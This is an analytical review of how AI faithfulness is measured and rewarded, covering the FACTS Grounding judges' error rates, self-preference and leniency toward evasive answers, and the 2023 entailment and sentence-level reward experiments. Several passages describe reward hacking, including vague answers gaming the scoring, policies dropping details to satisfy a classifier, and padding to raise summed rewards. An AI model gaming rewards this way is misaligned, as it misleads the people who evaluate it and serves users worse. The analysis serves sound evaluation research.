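The annotators had to avoid requests that need creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning, and questions about tone or an author's intentions. Jacovi and colleagues then checked every example by hand and discarded those that broke the rules, along with PDFs that text recognition had garbled. These exclusions make the judges' task easier, because few good answers will depend on a calculation or a long inference. They also let a model do well by staying close to the document's wording.

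Since the documents come from the web, models may have seen many of them in training. Jacovi and colleagues reply that the requests are new, that the score measures whether a model keeps to the document even when the document conflicts with its training data, and that all the leading models have trained on similar web data. The first argument seems the strongest, since people often ask models new questions about well-known texts.

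### Scoring an answer

Each judge gives one all-or-nothing verdict on the whole answer, so a single ungrounded claim fails it.

The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with each judge and kept the one whose verdicts best matched human labels. For Gemini and GPT-4o, the best prompt requires the judge to divide the answer into sentences and give each sentence one of four labels:

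- *supported*, if the document entails the sentence. The judge must quote an excerpt that fully entails it, and can join several excerpts together.
- *contradictory*, if the document shows the sentence to be false. The judge must quote the passage that does so.
- *unsupported*, if the document does neither.
- *no_rad*, if the sentence needs no support. Greetings, opinions, questions and disclaimers belong here.

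The judge also writes a short reason for each label. Suppose a cyclist asks how the closure of the Harbour Street footbridge will affect her, and a model writes four sentences. A judge that follows the prompt correctly would label them like this:

| Sentence in the answer | Label | Excerpt from the notice |
|---|---|---|
| The footbridge closed in March because of corrosion. | supported | "closed on 3 March after inspectors found corrosion" |
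| Repairs begin in April. | contradictory | "Repairs begin in May" |
| The Mill Lane crossing will add five minutes to your ride. | unsupported | none |
| Ride safely! | no_rad | none |

The answer fails, and would still fail if April were corrected to May, because the five-minute figure would remain unsupported. It would pass without the two faulty sentences, even though the cyclist would then not learn when the repairs begin or which crossing to use.

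The prompt also requires the judge to choose "unsupported" unless there is "straightforward, indisputable" evidence, and it allows outside knowledge only if that knowledge is trivial. A judge could therefore fail a whole answer for inferring that the bridge should reopen in July or August, whereas repeating "about ten weeks" avoids that risk.

Claude uses a simpler prompt that has it label each sentence accurate or inaccurate and then give a final verdict. The verdict must be "inaccurate" if any sentence is. With the four-label prompt, Claude would have failed 35% of the answers that people had judged grounded.

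Each judge scores a model by the percentage of its answers that the judge passes, and the model's overall score is the average of the three judges' scores. An answer that two judges pass therefore counts as two-thirds of a pass, not as a full pass by majority vote.

### How often the grounding judges are wrong

Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 402 answers, most of which were grounded. The table gives the results for the prompt they chose for each judge.

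| Judge | Macro-F1 | Ungrounded answers it passed | Grounded answers it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.5 | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 45% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 69.7 | 32% | 17% |

The macro-F1 scores are almost equal, but the judges make different mistakes. Gemini misses more than half of the ungrounded answers but rarely fails a grounded one, while GPT-4o catches more ungrounded answers and fails more grounded ones. Judging from the published rates, the test contained only about 62 ungrounded answers, so each figure in the third column has a margin of error of around 12 points. The results are also slightly inflated, because the same answers were used to choose the prompts and to test them.

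Checking the answer sentence by sentence made a large difference. When the prompt asked for a single verdict on the whole answer, GPT-4o passed 94% of the ungrounded answers, Gemini 95% and Claude 73%. Further checks can catch more errors, but they can also fail many grounded answers. In one variant, the judge labels each sentence and then has to confirm, from the quoted excerpt alone, that the excerpt entails the sentence. With this check, GPT-4o passed only 18% of the ungrounded answers but failed 39% of the grounded ones.

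These error rates limit how high or low a score can go. On average, the three judges would pass about 89% of answers from a model whose answers were all grounded, and about 45% from a model whose answers all contained an ungrounded claim. On the original leaderboard, before any disqualifications, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 85.8 and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 62.1. Correcting for the judges' errors gives about 93% grounded answers for Gemini and 40% for o1-preview, so a gap of 24 points may correspond to a real gap of more than 50. This calculation assumes the judges make mistakes at the same rates on every model's answers, which is probably not quite true.

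Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the human labels, as Seo and colleagues found in other datasets. Jacovi and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with each other. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), two people reviewed 100 answers to public health questions on several criteria. Their overall agreement was a macro-F1 of about 0.78, and a model judge agreed with one of them equally well. The FACTS judges scored lower, at about 0.70, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

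### Do judges favour their own answers?

Jacovi and colleagues used several judges partly because earlier research had found that models prefer their own writing. On their leaderboard, models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers, though the paper doesn't explain how they calculated this. Their published scores allow a rough check. The table below gives the percentage of answers each judge passed, averaged over the public and private prompts, before disqualifications.

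| Model that wrote the answers | Judge: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0 | 74.6 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 73.8 | 78.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4 | 73.3 | 85.0 |

As a judge, Claude scores its own answers 6.7 points above GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o scores its own half a point above Claude's. Gemini, whose own answers are not being compared here, scores Claude's one point above GPT-4o's. Most of Claude's gap comes from the low scores it gives GPT-4o, since it also scores Gemini's answers 5.3 points above GPT-4o's. Both Claude and GPT-4o therefore seem to favour their own answers, but Claude's preference is weaker than the 6.7-point gap suggests. Its low scores for GPT-4o may also be right, if it detects errors that the other judges miss.

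*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a way to separate favouritism from ordinary error. On hard questions, a judge sometimes prefers its own wrong answer only because it can't tell which answer is right. The paper measures how often the judge makes the same mistake in favour of another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess over that rate as self-preference. The 3.23% figure has no such baseline.

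Other recent results suggest that self-preference may be small when judges can't identify an answer's author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so writing style couldn't reveal the author, and self-preference disappeared. When the researchers labelled selections as the judge's own or another's, scores rose for "own" and fell for "other", even when the labels were false. The FACTS judges' prompts don't name the author, which should avoid the effect of labels, but the answers are ordinary prose whose recognizable style could reveal the author.

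Even without favouritism, a judge can score its own answers too highly. If it misread a table when writing an answer, it may misread the table the same way when checking that answer. Averaging over judges from different developers reduces this problem too.

The choice of judge matters more for the level of the scores. In the table above, Gemini's verdicts average 89 and GPT-4o's 74 on the same answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, similarly found no sign that judges favoured themselves, but substantial disagreement between them. An average over the same judges is still useful for ranking models, but adding or removing a judge can change every score and affect close rankings. Without Claude's verdicts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o would shrink from 2.4 points to about a quarter of a point.

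### Catching evasive answers

A model could pass the grounding test by writing only vague answers, so another test disqualifies answers that don't properly address the request. In one example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and the model replies that it's renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". In another, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue.

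The same three models judge eligibility, as follows:

1. The judge lists the instructions in the request, including implied ones, and ranks them by importance.
2. It checks whether the answer meets each instruction fully, partly or not at all, and does the same for a baseline answer that it receives for comparison.
3. It concludes that the answer has no issues, minor issues or major issues.
4. If all three judges find major issues, the answer counts as inaccurate, even if everything in it is grounded. Otherwise it stays eligible.

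Jacovi and colleagues chose this lenient rule to filter out only the worst answers and keep the benchmark focused on grounding. An answer that leaves out half of what the user wanted can remain eligible if even one judge considers the omission minor.

FACTS Grounding tested its judges on 450 answers with human labels. Their macro-F1 scores were low, at 60.9 for Claude, 56.3 for Gemini and 55.2 for GPT-4o. The paper gives false positive and false negative rates without defining which class is positive. The rates imply 150 positive answers and 300 negative ones, and the judges missed between 63% and 81% of the positives.

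The leaderboard contradicts the reading that "positive" means eligible. Under that reading, the judges would have accepted only 37%, 26% and 19% of the eligible answers. Even if no two judges accepted the same answer, that adds up to 83%, so all three would have rejected at least 17% of the eligible answers. But Jacovi and colleagues state that disqualification lowered scores by 1% to 5%, and the average scores in their tables fell by between 0.4 points (o1-preview) and 2.9 points (Gemini 1.5 Flash).

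"Positive" must therefore mean ineligible, which gives these results:

| Judge | Ineligible answers it caught | Eligible answers it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 5% |

These judges were right 67% to 70% of the time on this test, while a judge that accepted every answer would have been right 67% of the time. An answer is disqualified only if all three judges agree, so together they can catch at most the 19% that GPT-4o catches. If their verdicts were independent, they would catch only 2%. The true figure is probably between the two, because judges tend to agree on the worst cases.

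This makes the small drop in scores hard to interpret. If every disqualification was correct and the judges caught 19% of the evasive answers, Gemini 1.5 Flash's 2.9-point loss would mean that about 15% of its answers were evasive. But the judges may wrongly flag up to 5% of eligible answers, which could account for the whole drop. The top four models lost 2.0 to 2.9 points each, and the other five lost at most 1.2. Evasion may therefore have raised the best scores slightly more than the others, but the test is too weak to show whether it did.

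The eligibility judges receive the request but not the document. When Jacovi and colleagues included the document, the judges caught even fewer bad answers (26% for Claude, 8% for Gemini and 11% for GPT-4o). Without the document, a judge can detect that an answer about wind energy is vague, but it can't identify which important details the document contained. It may accept a fluent answer that gives two minor drawbacks and omits the main one.

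Refusals come in two forms, which the scoring treats differently. A refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" makes no claim about the document, so it passes the grounding test and only the eligibility test can reject it. All three judges would probably recognize such an obvious failure, but Jacovi and colleagues don't report results separately for refusals. "The document doesn't give the reasons" is a claim, which a grounding judge can check against the document and find false. The annotators wrote only requests that the documents can answer, so neither form of refusal should be right, and FACTS Grounding can't show whether a model abstains when it should.

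Giving vague answers is the safer way to exploit the scoring. Suppose a model gave a vague but fully grounded answer to every prompt, and the grounding judges passed them all. If the eligibility judges caught 19% of these answers, the model would score 81, higher than seven of the nine models on the original leaderboard. The real score might be lower, because answers as empty as the published examples are probably easier to catch than the typical bad answer in the test. Still, a developer who used this scoring as a training reward would have good reason to expect vaguer answers.

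### Version 2

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a second version in December 2025, as part of a larger set of benchmarks that also test recall from memory, web search and answering questions about images. The Grounding prompts are the same, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 replace the three original judges. Cheng and colleagues also slightly reworded the grounding prompt.

The new judges reached a macro-F1 of about 65 on 320 answers with human labels. The original judges had scored 70 to 71, but on different answers. On the same 320 answers, the original judges with the old prompt scored only 53 to 60. They passed 71% to 85% of the ungrounded answers, far more than in their earlier test, perhaps because the newer answers contain subtler errors.

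The small change in wording had a large effect on the stricter of the new judges:

| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1 | Ungrounded answers it passed | Grounded answers it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, old prompt | 61.8 | 72% | 7% |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 65.2 | 32% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, old prompt | 63.4 | 62% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 65.3 | 51% | 17% |

(The percentages in the last two columns follow from the published precision and recall.)

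With the new prompt, GPT-5 catches many more ungrounded answers, but it also wrongly rejects more than a quarter of the grounded ones. Its overall accuracy fell from 79% to 72%, although its macro-F1 rose. A stricter judge may be reasonable for a benchmark, where it separates the scores of strong models more widely, but using it as a reward would penalize many faithful answers.

Cheng and colleagues tested fifteen models. These are some of the Grounding scores, with margins of error between 2.0 and 3.3 points:

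| Model | Version 2 score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| o3 | 36.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 |

These numbers aren't comparable with scores from version 1. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects developers' own figures, lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3. Their version 2 scores are 14 and 15 points lower on the same prompts. The models may have changed slightly between the tests, but the new judges and prompt probably explain most of the difference. Moonshot AI's reported score of 88.5 for its model Kimi K2 also predates version 2, so it doesn't show that Kimi K2 is more faithful than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

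At the new judges' error rates, a model whose answers were all grounded would score about 78, only four points above Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model with an ungrounded claim in every answer would score about 42. But o3 and o4-mini scored well below 42, so the judges' error rates must differ between models. Perhaps the judges catch these two models' ungrounded answers more often because they contain more errors, or more obvious ones. The ceiling of 78 is therefore only approximate. Even so, differences of a few points between the best models may depend largely on how often the judges wrongly fail each model's faithful answers.

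Newer models didn't always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it was much better at recalling facts from memory (76.4 against 63.2). GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. These newer models may be less faithful, or they may have written longer answers with more claims that could fail. Cheng and colleagues don't report answer lengths or the number of disqualifications, so we can't distinguish between these explanations.

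Their benchmark for questions about images measures completeness more directly. Annotators list the essential facts for each question, and an answer must cover them without contradicting them. The judge's verdicts on coverage reached a macro-F1 of 72.3, well above the original eligibility judges' 55 to 61. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (67.7% of answers against 59.9%), but fewer of its answers were free of contradictions (58.8% against 64.7%). A single Grounding score would hide a trade-off like this. Lists of essential facts for the 1,719 documents would reveal it, but people would have to write them.

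The change of judges may also affect favouritism, because both judges now come from companies with models near the top of the table, while only competitors' models judge Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Judges may also favour other models from the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies that found this preference, but warns that simple comparisons can confuse it with real differences in quality. Cheng and colleagues don't publish each judge's scores for version 2, so readers can't make the comparison that was possible for version 1.

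### The leaderboard in 2026

GPT-5.2 led the Grounding leaderboard with 76.17% as of 25 March 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). That score is two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's in December and below the approximate ceiling of 78. A further gain of a few points would be hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges fail that model's faithful answers.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, a piece for journalists deciding how to use AI tools, lists Google's role among its caveats. Google designed the benchmark, its subsidiary Kaggle runs the evaluations, and a Google model is one of the judges. Outsiders can repeat part of the test because the 860 public prompts and the original judges' prompts are available, but they can't check the scores on the private half.

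*Thomson* (2026), a report on a newly trained family of models, uses the public prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. It keeps the lenient rule that one judge's approval is enough to make an answer eligible. Using judges from three developers should reduce the effect of any favouritism, but the different panel also puts the scores on another scale. The scores can therefore be used to compare models within the report, but not to infer how they would rank on Google's leaderboard.

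## The 2023 experiments: entailment rewards for summaries and sentence-level rewards for answers

Two groups of researchers trained language models on rewards for faithfulness in 2023, before FACTS Grounding existed. One rewarded short news summaries that an entailment classifier accepted. The other rewarded longer answers sentence by sentence and added a separate reward for completeness. Both groups used models from the T5 family, which are now small and old, but they also reported output length and examined copying, so readers can estimate how much of each gain came from saying less.

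### Rewarding summaries that the article entails

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, to summarize BBC articles from XSum, a dataset that uses each article's opening sentence as the summary and the rest as the source. The opening sentences often contain names and figures that don't appear again, and earlier researchers had found that only about 20% of these sentences follow from the rest of the article. A model that learns to imitate them also learns to add unsupported details.

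Roit and colleagues first trained the model to imitate the summaries anyway, so that it would learn the task. They then used this model, which they call the anchor, as the starting point for reinforcement learning:

1. The policy writes a summary of an article.
2. The entailment classifier from Honovich and colleagues estimates the probability P that the article entails the whole summary.
3. The policy receives log P at the end of the summary and nothing before that.
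4. A KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the anchor.

The total reward for a summary is

(1 − α) · log P + α · log(anchor's probability ÷ policy's probability),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, training ends with a policy that multiplies the anchor's probability for each summary by P raised to the power (1 − α)/α, then rescales. The power is 4 if α is 0.2 and 9 if α is 0.1. Suppose the anchor finds two summaries equally likely, and the classifier gives one a P of 0.95 and the other 0.5. The trained policy would prefer the first by a factor of 13 with α at 0.2, and by a factor of about 320 with α at 0.1. How much of the article a summary conveys matters only if the anchor already favoured informative summaries.

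The table compares the anchor with two trained policies. Three people rated each summary for a sample of 100 articles.

| | Anchor | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accepts the summary | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Raters find it fully supported | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Raters find that it captures the main idea | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Raters find it concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
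| Average length | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of its words that appear in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Word overlap with the reference summary (ROUGE-1) | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |

The raters were much stricter than the classifier, but with α at 0.1 both scores rose by almost the same amount, 31 points for the classifier and 29 for the raters. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes, the classifier's score should have risen much more than the raters'. Roit and colleagues also tried a simpler use of the same classifier, removing the training examples it rejected and repeating the ordinary supervised training. This helped far less, and the raters found only 31.3% of the summaries fully supported.

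The classifier missed most of the remaining errors. By majority vote, the raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries from the α = 0.1 policy, and 28 of these added a small detail that wasn't in the article, such as a name, a number or a role. One summary correctly described a man named Kevin O'Malley as an ambassador, but the article didn't give his job. The classifier accepted most of these 28 summaries, perhaps because it had learned the same facts during its own training, so the reward didn't discourage the policy from adding such details.

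### How much came from saying less

The α = 0.1 policy's summaries were 18% shorter than the anchor's. If errors were spread evenly over the words, that much shortening would raise the share of fully supported summaries from 27% to about 35%. The actual share was 57%, so under that assumption the shortening would explain only about a quarter of the gain.

But the policy cut selectively. Roit and colleagues saved summaries at several points during training with α at 0.2 and examined 60 cases in which the classifier changed its verdict, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 cases the policy had dropped a detail. For example, a summary about two arrests after a child's death no longer mentioned that the police suspected manslaughter. In 13 cases it had replaced something specific with something broader, so that two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". It had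 also changed the main claim in 16 cases and swapped one person or thing for another in eight. Some cases belong to more than one group, so up to two thirds of the changes made the summary less specific.

This may be a good tradeoff for a one-sentence summary, especially if the anchor's detail had no support in the source. The raters also found that the shorter summaries captured the main idea more often. However, they answered only four yes-or-no questions, on whether the summary was understandable, supported, on the main idea and free of inessential detail. A summary that omitted a useful secondary fact would not score lower on any of them.

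The two policies in the table also differ in how randomly they chose words, so Roit and colleagues varied α separately. With a weaker penalty, the classifier accepted more summaries, and the summaries became shorter, used more of the article's vocabulary and looked less like the references. The researchers attribute the shortening to the policy "learning to mention fewer details" to avoid inconsistencies.

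Model size also affected summary length. With the same settings, a policy with 220 million parameters learned to write summaries half as long as the references, while summaries from policies with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed only slightly in length. Roit and colleagues suspect that a larger anchor is better at giving low probability to uninformative summaries. If so, the drift penalty protects against reward hacking only when the starting model is good enough to do this.

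The policy also shortened its summaries less when there were few errors to remove. For Reddit posts, the classifier already accepted 94.1% of the supervised model's summaries. Training raised this to 99.4%, and the summaries became only 4% shorter.

### Rewarding parts of an answer separately

A single reward at the end gives the policy no information about which words caused a bad score. This matters little for one sentence but more for a paragraph. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, therefore trained three reward models, each of which looks for a different kind of error:

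| Reward model | Errors it looks for | When the policy receives the reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text | After each sub-sentence (split at commas and semicolons) | 0.3 |
| Factual support | Facts that the passages contradict or don't contain | After each sentence | 0.5 |
| Completeness | Missing information | After the whole answer | 0.3 |

The first two models give +1 to a part without errors and −1 to a part with an error. The completeness model gives a score with no fixed range. Suppose the resident who asked about the Harbour Street footbridge gets this reply: "The footbridge closed in March, after inspectors found corrosion in its cables. The repairs will take six weeks." If the reward models are correct, each of the three sub-sentences gets 0.3 for relevance. For support, the first sentence gets 0.5 and the second gets −0.5, right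 after the wrong number of weeks. The completeness reward comes at the end of the reply.

The questions come from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions that often need more than one answer. For example, two men served as prime minister of Canada in 1920, so an answer that names only one is incomplete. Each question comes with passages from Wikipedia. Wu and colleagues trained T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers, then had it answer another 2,853 training questions. Annotators marked the errors in these answers, listed what was missing and wrote corrected versions. They found missing information in 75% of the answers.

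To build the completeness reward model, Wu and colleagues matched each part of a corrected answer to the passage sentence it most resembled. They matched four new answers from the language model in the same way and ranked them by how well they covered the same passage sentences. They then trained the reward model on the resulting 6,821 pairs to predict which of two answers is more complete.

The same annotators also compared whole answers to the same questions, and Wu and colleagues trained a single preference reward model on their choices. Both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question. On held-out data, the preference model matched the human choice in 57.2% of pairs, while the completeness model was right in 70.9%. Incompleteness is apparently easier for a reward model to learn than overall quality.

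After reinforcement learning with the three rewards, the support model accepted 81.6% of the sentences in the policy's answers, compared with 78.1% with the preference reward and 74.9% before reinforcement learning. The support model's scores are biased towards the three-reward policy, which was trained on them, but human annotators also found fewer factual errors in that policy's answers. They judged its answers more complete than the preference-trained policy's on 19.5% of 200 questions and less complete on 9.5%. For overall quality, they preferred its answers 30.5% of the time and the preference-trained policy's 24.5% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

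This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding each sentence, because the two reward models were also trained on different labels. A second experiment in the same paper isolates it better. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, applying the same existing toxicity scorer either once per text or after every sentence. The average worst toxicity score fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards.

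### What each reward contributed

Wu and colleagues then removed one reward model at a time. The scores below come from the reward models themselves, on the development set.

| Rewards used | Relevant sub-sentences | Supported sentences | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
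| No support reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Removing the completeness reward made answers shorter and less complete, but they were still slightly more complete than the starting model's, probably because the other two rewards are summed over the answer. Each relevant, supported sentence earns at least 0.8, so the policy loses reward by stopping early. Roit's reward instead depends on the probability that the article entails the whole summary, which another claim can only lower.

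Adding up rewards creates the opposite incentive, to write more. An irrelevant but well-supported sentence with no commas loses 0.3 for relevance and earns 0.5 for support, for a net gain of 0.2. If the sentence has two parts, both irrelevant, it loses 0.3 for each, for a net loss of 0.1. Small changes in the weights can therefore determine whether padding increases the total reward. When Wu and colleagues lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.3 and then to 0.2, the average length on the test set rose from 75 to 99 and then 110. The completeness score rose from −0.23 to 0.14 and then 0.24.

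The share of supported sentences also rose, from 76.0% to 81.6% and 86.0%, probably because the longer answers took more of their text from the passages, and a passage supports sentences copied from it.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized in 2012. The passages give only the cost of the whole disaster, about $2 billion, which includes scrapping the ship and compensating victims. The policy without the support reward wrongly gave this as the cost of raising the ship. The policy with all three rewards copied the sentence about the total cost almost word for word. Its answer is faithful, but it doesn't tell the reader that the passages lack the cost of raising the ship, although abstaining in this way would have been justified.

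### Separating faithfulness from copying

If a model replies to the resident by pasting in the council's notice, the notice supports every word of the reply. Copying can therefore raise a faithfulness score even if the model gets no better at paraphrasing, combining or condensing information. *FEQA* (2020) had already reported that factual errors become more frequent as summaries copy less.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, proposed a way to control for this. They measured copying by *coverage*, the share of a summary's words that appear in the source. They divided the training data into four groups by the coverage of the reference summaries and trained a separate model on each group. None of these models used a method to improve faithfulness, so they serve as baselines for each level of copying. By this standard, a new system improves faithfulness only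 if it is more faithful than a baseline that copies the same amount.

On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a news story, the model that copied least of the four had 50.3% coverage and 71.8% faithfulness, as rated by human annotators. The model that copied most had 86.9% coverage and 89.2% faithfulness. The table compares other systems with these controls, using straight lines between the four models to estimate a control's faithfulness at each level of coverage.

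| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control at the same coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation (ignores training examples that the model finds hardest to predict) | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE (trains only on words that a checker accepts) | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector (picks the least copied summary that a checker accepts) | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

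Ladhak and colleagues conclude that Loss Truncation and similar methods improved faithfulness mainly by copying more. These numbers support a weaker claim, that simply training on summaries that copy more works about as well. Loss Truncation gained 3.8 points over the ordinary model, but the control rose by only 0.6 points between the coverage levels of those two models. With 200 articles per system, differences of two or three points, including the selector's advantage, could also be due to chance.

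Roit and colleagues didn't build such a control, but the Gigaword results allow a rough comparison. Where the control rises fastest, faithfulness increases by about 0.7 points for each point of coverage. The α = 0.1 policy raised coverage by 6 points. At that rate, faithfulness would rise by less than 5 points, but human raters found a gain of 29. Coverage also rises when a policy stops inventing names, so part of the increase may not be copying. The omitted details remain a more serious alternative explanation than copying.

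Wu and colleagues report no measure of copying, so it is harder to rule out in their experiments. Their support model made many of its mistakes on sentences that rephrased the passages heavily, so paraphrasing was riskier for the policy than quoting. The researchers ranked the completeness model's training pairs by matching answers to passage sentences, which may also have favoured quotation. In several of the paper's examples, the trained policy's answer consists almost entirely of sentences from Wikipedia.

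Some researchers see copying as a solution. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, found that answers in RAGTruth with more copied text had fewer unsupported statements, and trained a model to copy on purpose. This seems reasonable for a contract or a drug label, where the exact wording matters, but it may make answers less helpful for other uses. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) cites an audit of deployed systems in which answers that copied more from the cited pages had more accurate citations, but answers with more accurate citations seemed less useful to people.

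### Later completeness rewards

Researchers have since built on these two experiments more than they have repeated them. The completeness reward has lasted in several forms, including in work on factuality. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model to answer questions from memory and checked its claims against web searches. They point out that one correct fact and fifty correct facts have the same precision, but one is much easier to produce. If an answer has T claims, of which F are correct, its reward is

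F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

The middle term is a completeness reward, which encourages detail. Suppose an answer has ten correct claims and the policy could add an eleventh. Without the second and third terms, adding it raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 91% likely to be correct. If λ is 0.1, the threshold falls to 82%. If λ is 1, it falls to 44%, which encourages guessing because the policy gains by adding some claims that are more likely to be wrong than right.

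The last term is included because detail can be irrelevant. In an early experiment, the model answered a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes with one sentence about him and a long series of correct facts about immigration law. With all three terms, the share of incorrect claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks, while the number of correct claims per answer rose by 23%, so the improvement didn't come from shorter answers. These results measure whether claims are true, not whether a supplied source supports them.

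Studies of summarization have found the same tension. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), a policy rewarded only for keeping to the source's topics covered fewer of them, while one rewarded only for coverage strayed more from them. Rewarding the harmonic mean of the two gave a better balance. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarize an AI agent's history by testing how well the missing parts can be reconstructed from the summary. Its reward adds precision and recall, then subtracts a penalty for length, because copying the whole history would otherwise score well.

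The full reward in *MaxIM* (2026) combines informativeness, consistency and success at the user's task. When the researchers trained on informativeness alone, without a faithfulness reward, the rate of contradictions in summaries of chatbot conversations rose from 4.27% to 6.48%.

### What happened to the other parts

In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) kept Roit's entailment reward to discourage hallucination, but penalized the policy for departing from a larger teacher model instead of from its own starting point. This could help with small policies, whose starting points may be too weak to prevent the collapse in length that Roit and colleagues saw.

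Later researchers have kept Wu's sentence rewards but tried to avoid the human error labels. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) trains a model to score each sentence using ordinary preferences between whole answers, so no one has to mark errors. The model beat a comparable whole-answer reward model by an average of 2.7% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. However, its sentence scores reflect general preference rather than specifically whether a source supports the sentence.

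Researchers disagree about whether rewards should be even finer. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that finer rewards are not always better, and that stable training depends on dividing text into meaningful units such as sentences. Researchers disagree less about the cost of labels. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) treats Wu's experiment as an early proof of concept whose annotation can't scale to the amounts of data in modern training. Wu and colleagues had already asked whether a model such as GPT-4 could provide the detailed feedback instead of people.

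## Kimi K2 and TRM: sentence-level judges used as reward models

Companies have since used sentence-level judges to train much larger models than those in the 2023 experiments. Moonshot AI used one to train Kimi K2, a model of about a trillion parameters released in July 2025, but published very little about the judge. Researchers at Tencent described their judge, TRM, in detail. It checks whether the documents support each sentence, but it rewards the policy for true sentences whether or not the documents support them.

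### What Moonshot disclosed

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), a 32-page technical report, covers the judge in four sentences. Faithfulness matters, the team explains, for a model that uses tools over many turns and builds on its own reasoning. Inspired by FACTS Grounding, the team trained a sentence-level judge to find sentences that make a factual claim "without supporting evidence in context", and used it as a reward model. The team calls the judge effective but gives no figures.

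The account of K2's training omits the judge's size, training data and accuracy. It also doesn't explain how the verdicts on separate sentences are combined into one reward, although this rule largely determines whether a policy can earn a higher reward by writing less. It reports no refusal rate and no ablation comparing K2 with a version trained without the judge.

The word "context" is also ambiguous. K2 is meant to work as an agent, so its context can include search results, program output and its own earlier reasoning. If the judge counts that reasoning as evidence, K2 could invent a figure in one step and rely on it in the next without penalty.

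The Kimi Team lists the judge among its "verifiable rewards", next to unit tests for code, even though its verdicts come from a learned model that a policy might exploit. For prompts that test instruction following, the team added a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have followed the instructions, but it describes no such check for faithfulness.

### The other rewards

Reinforcement learning often makes answers longer, so the Kimi Team set a maximum number of tokens for each type of task. During training, they cut off and penalize any answer that exceeds the limit. This stops the policy from increasing its reward indefinitely by adding text, though it doesn't reward brevity below the limit.

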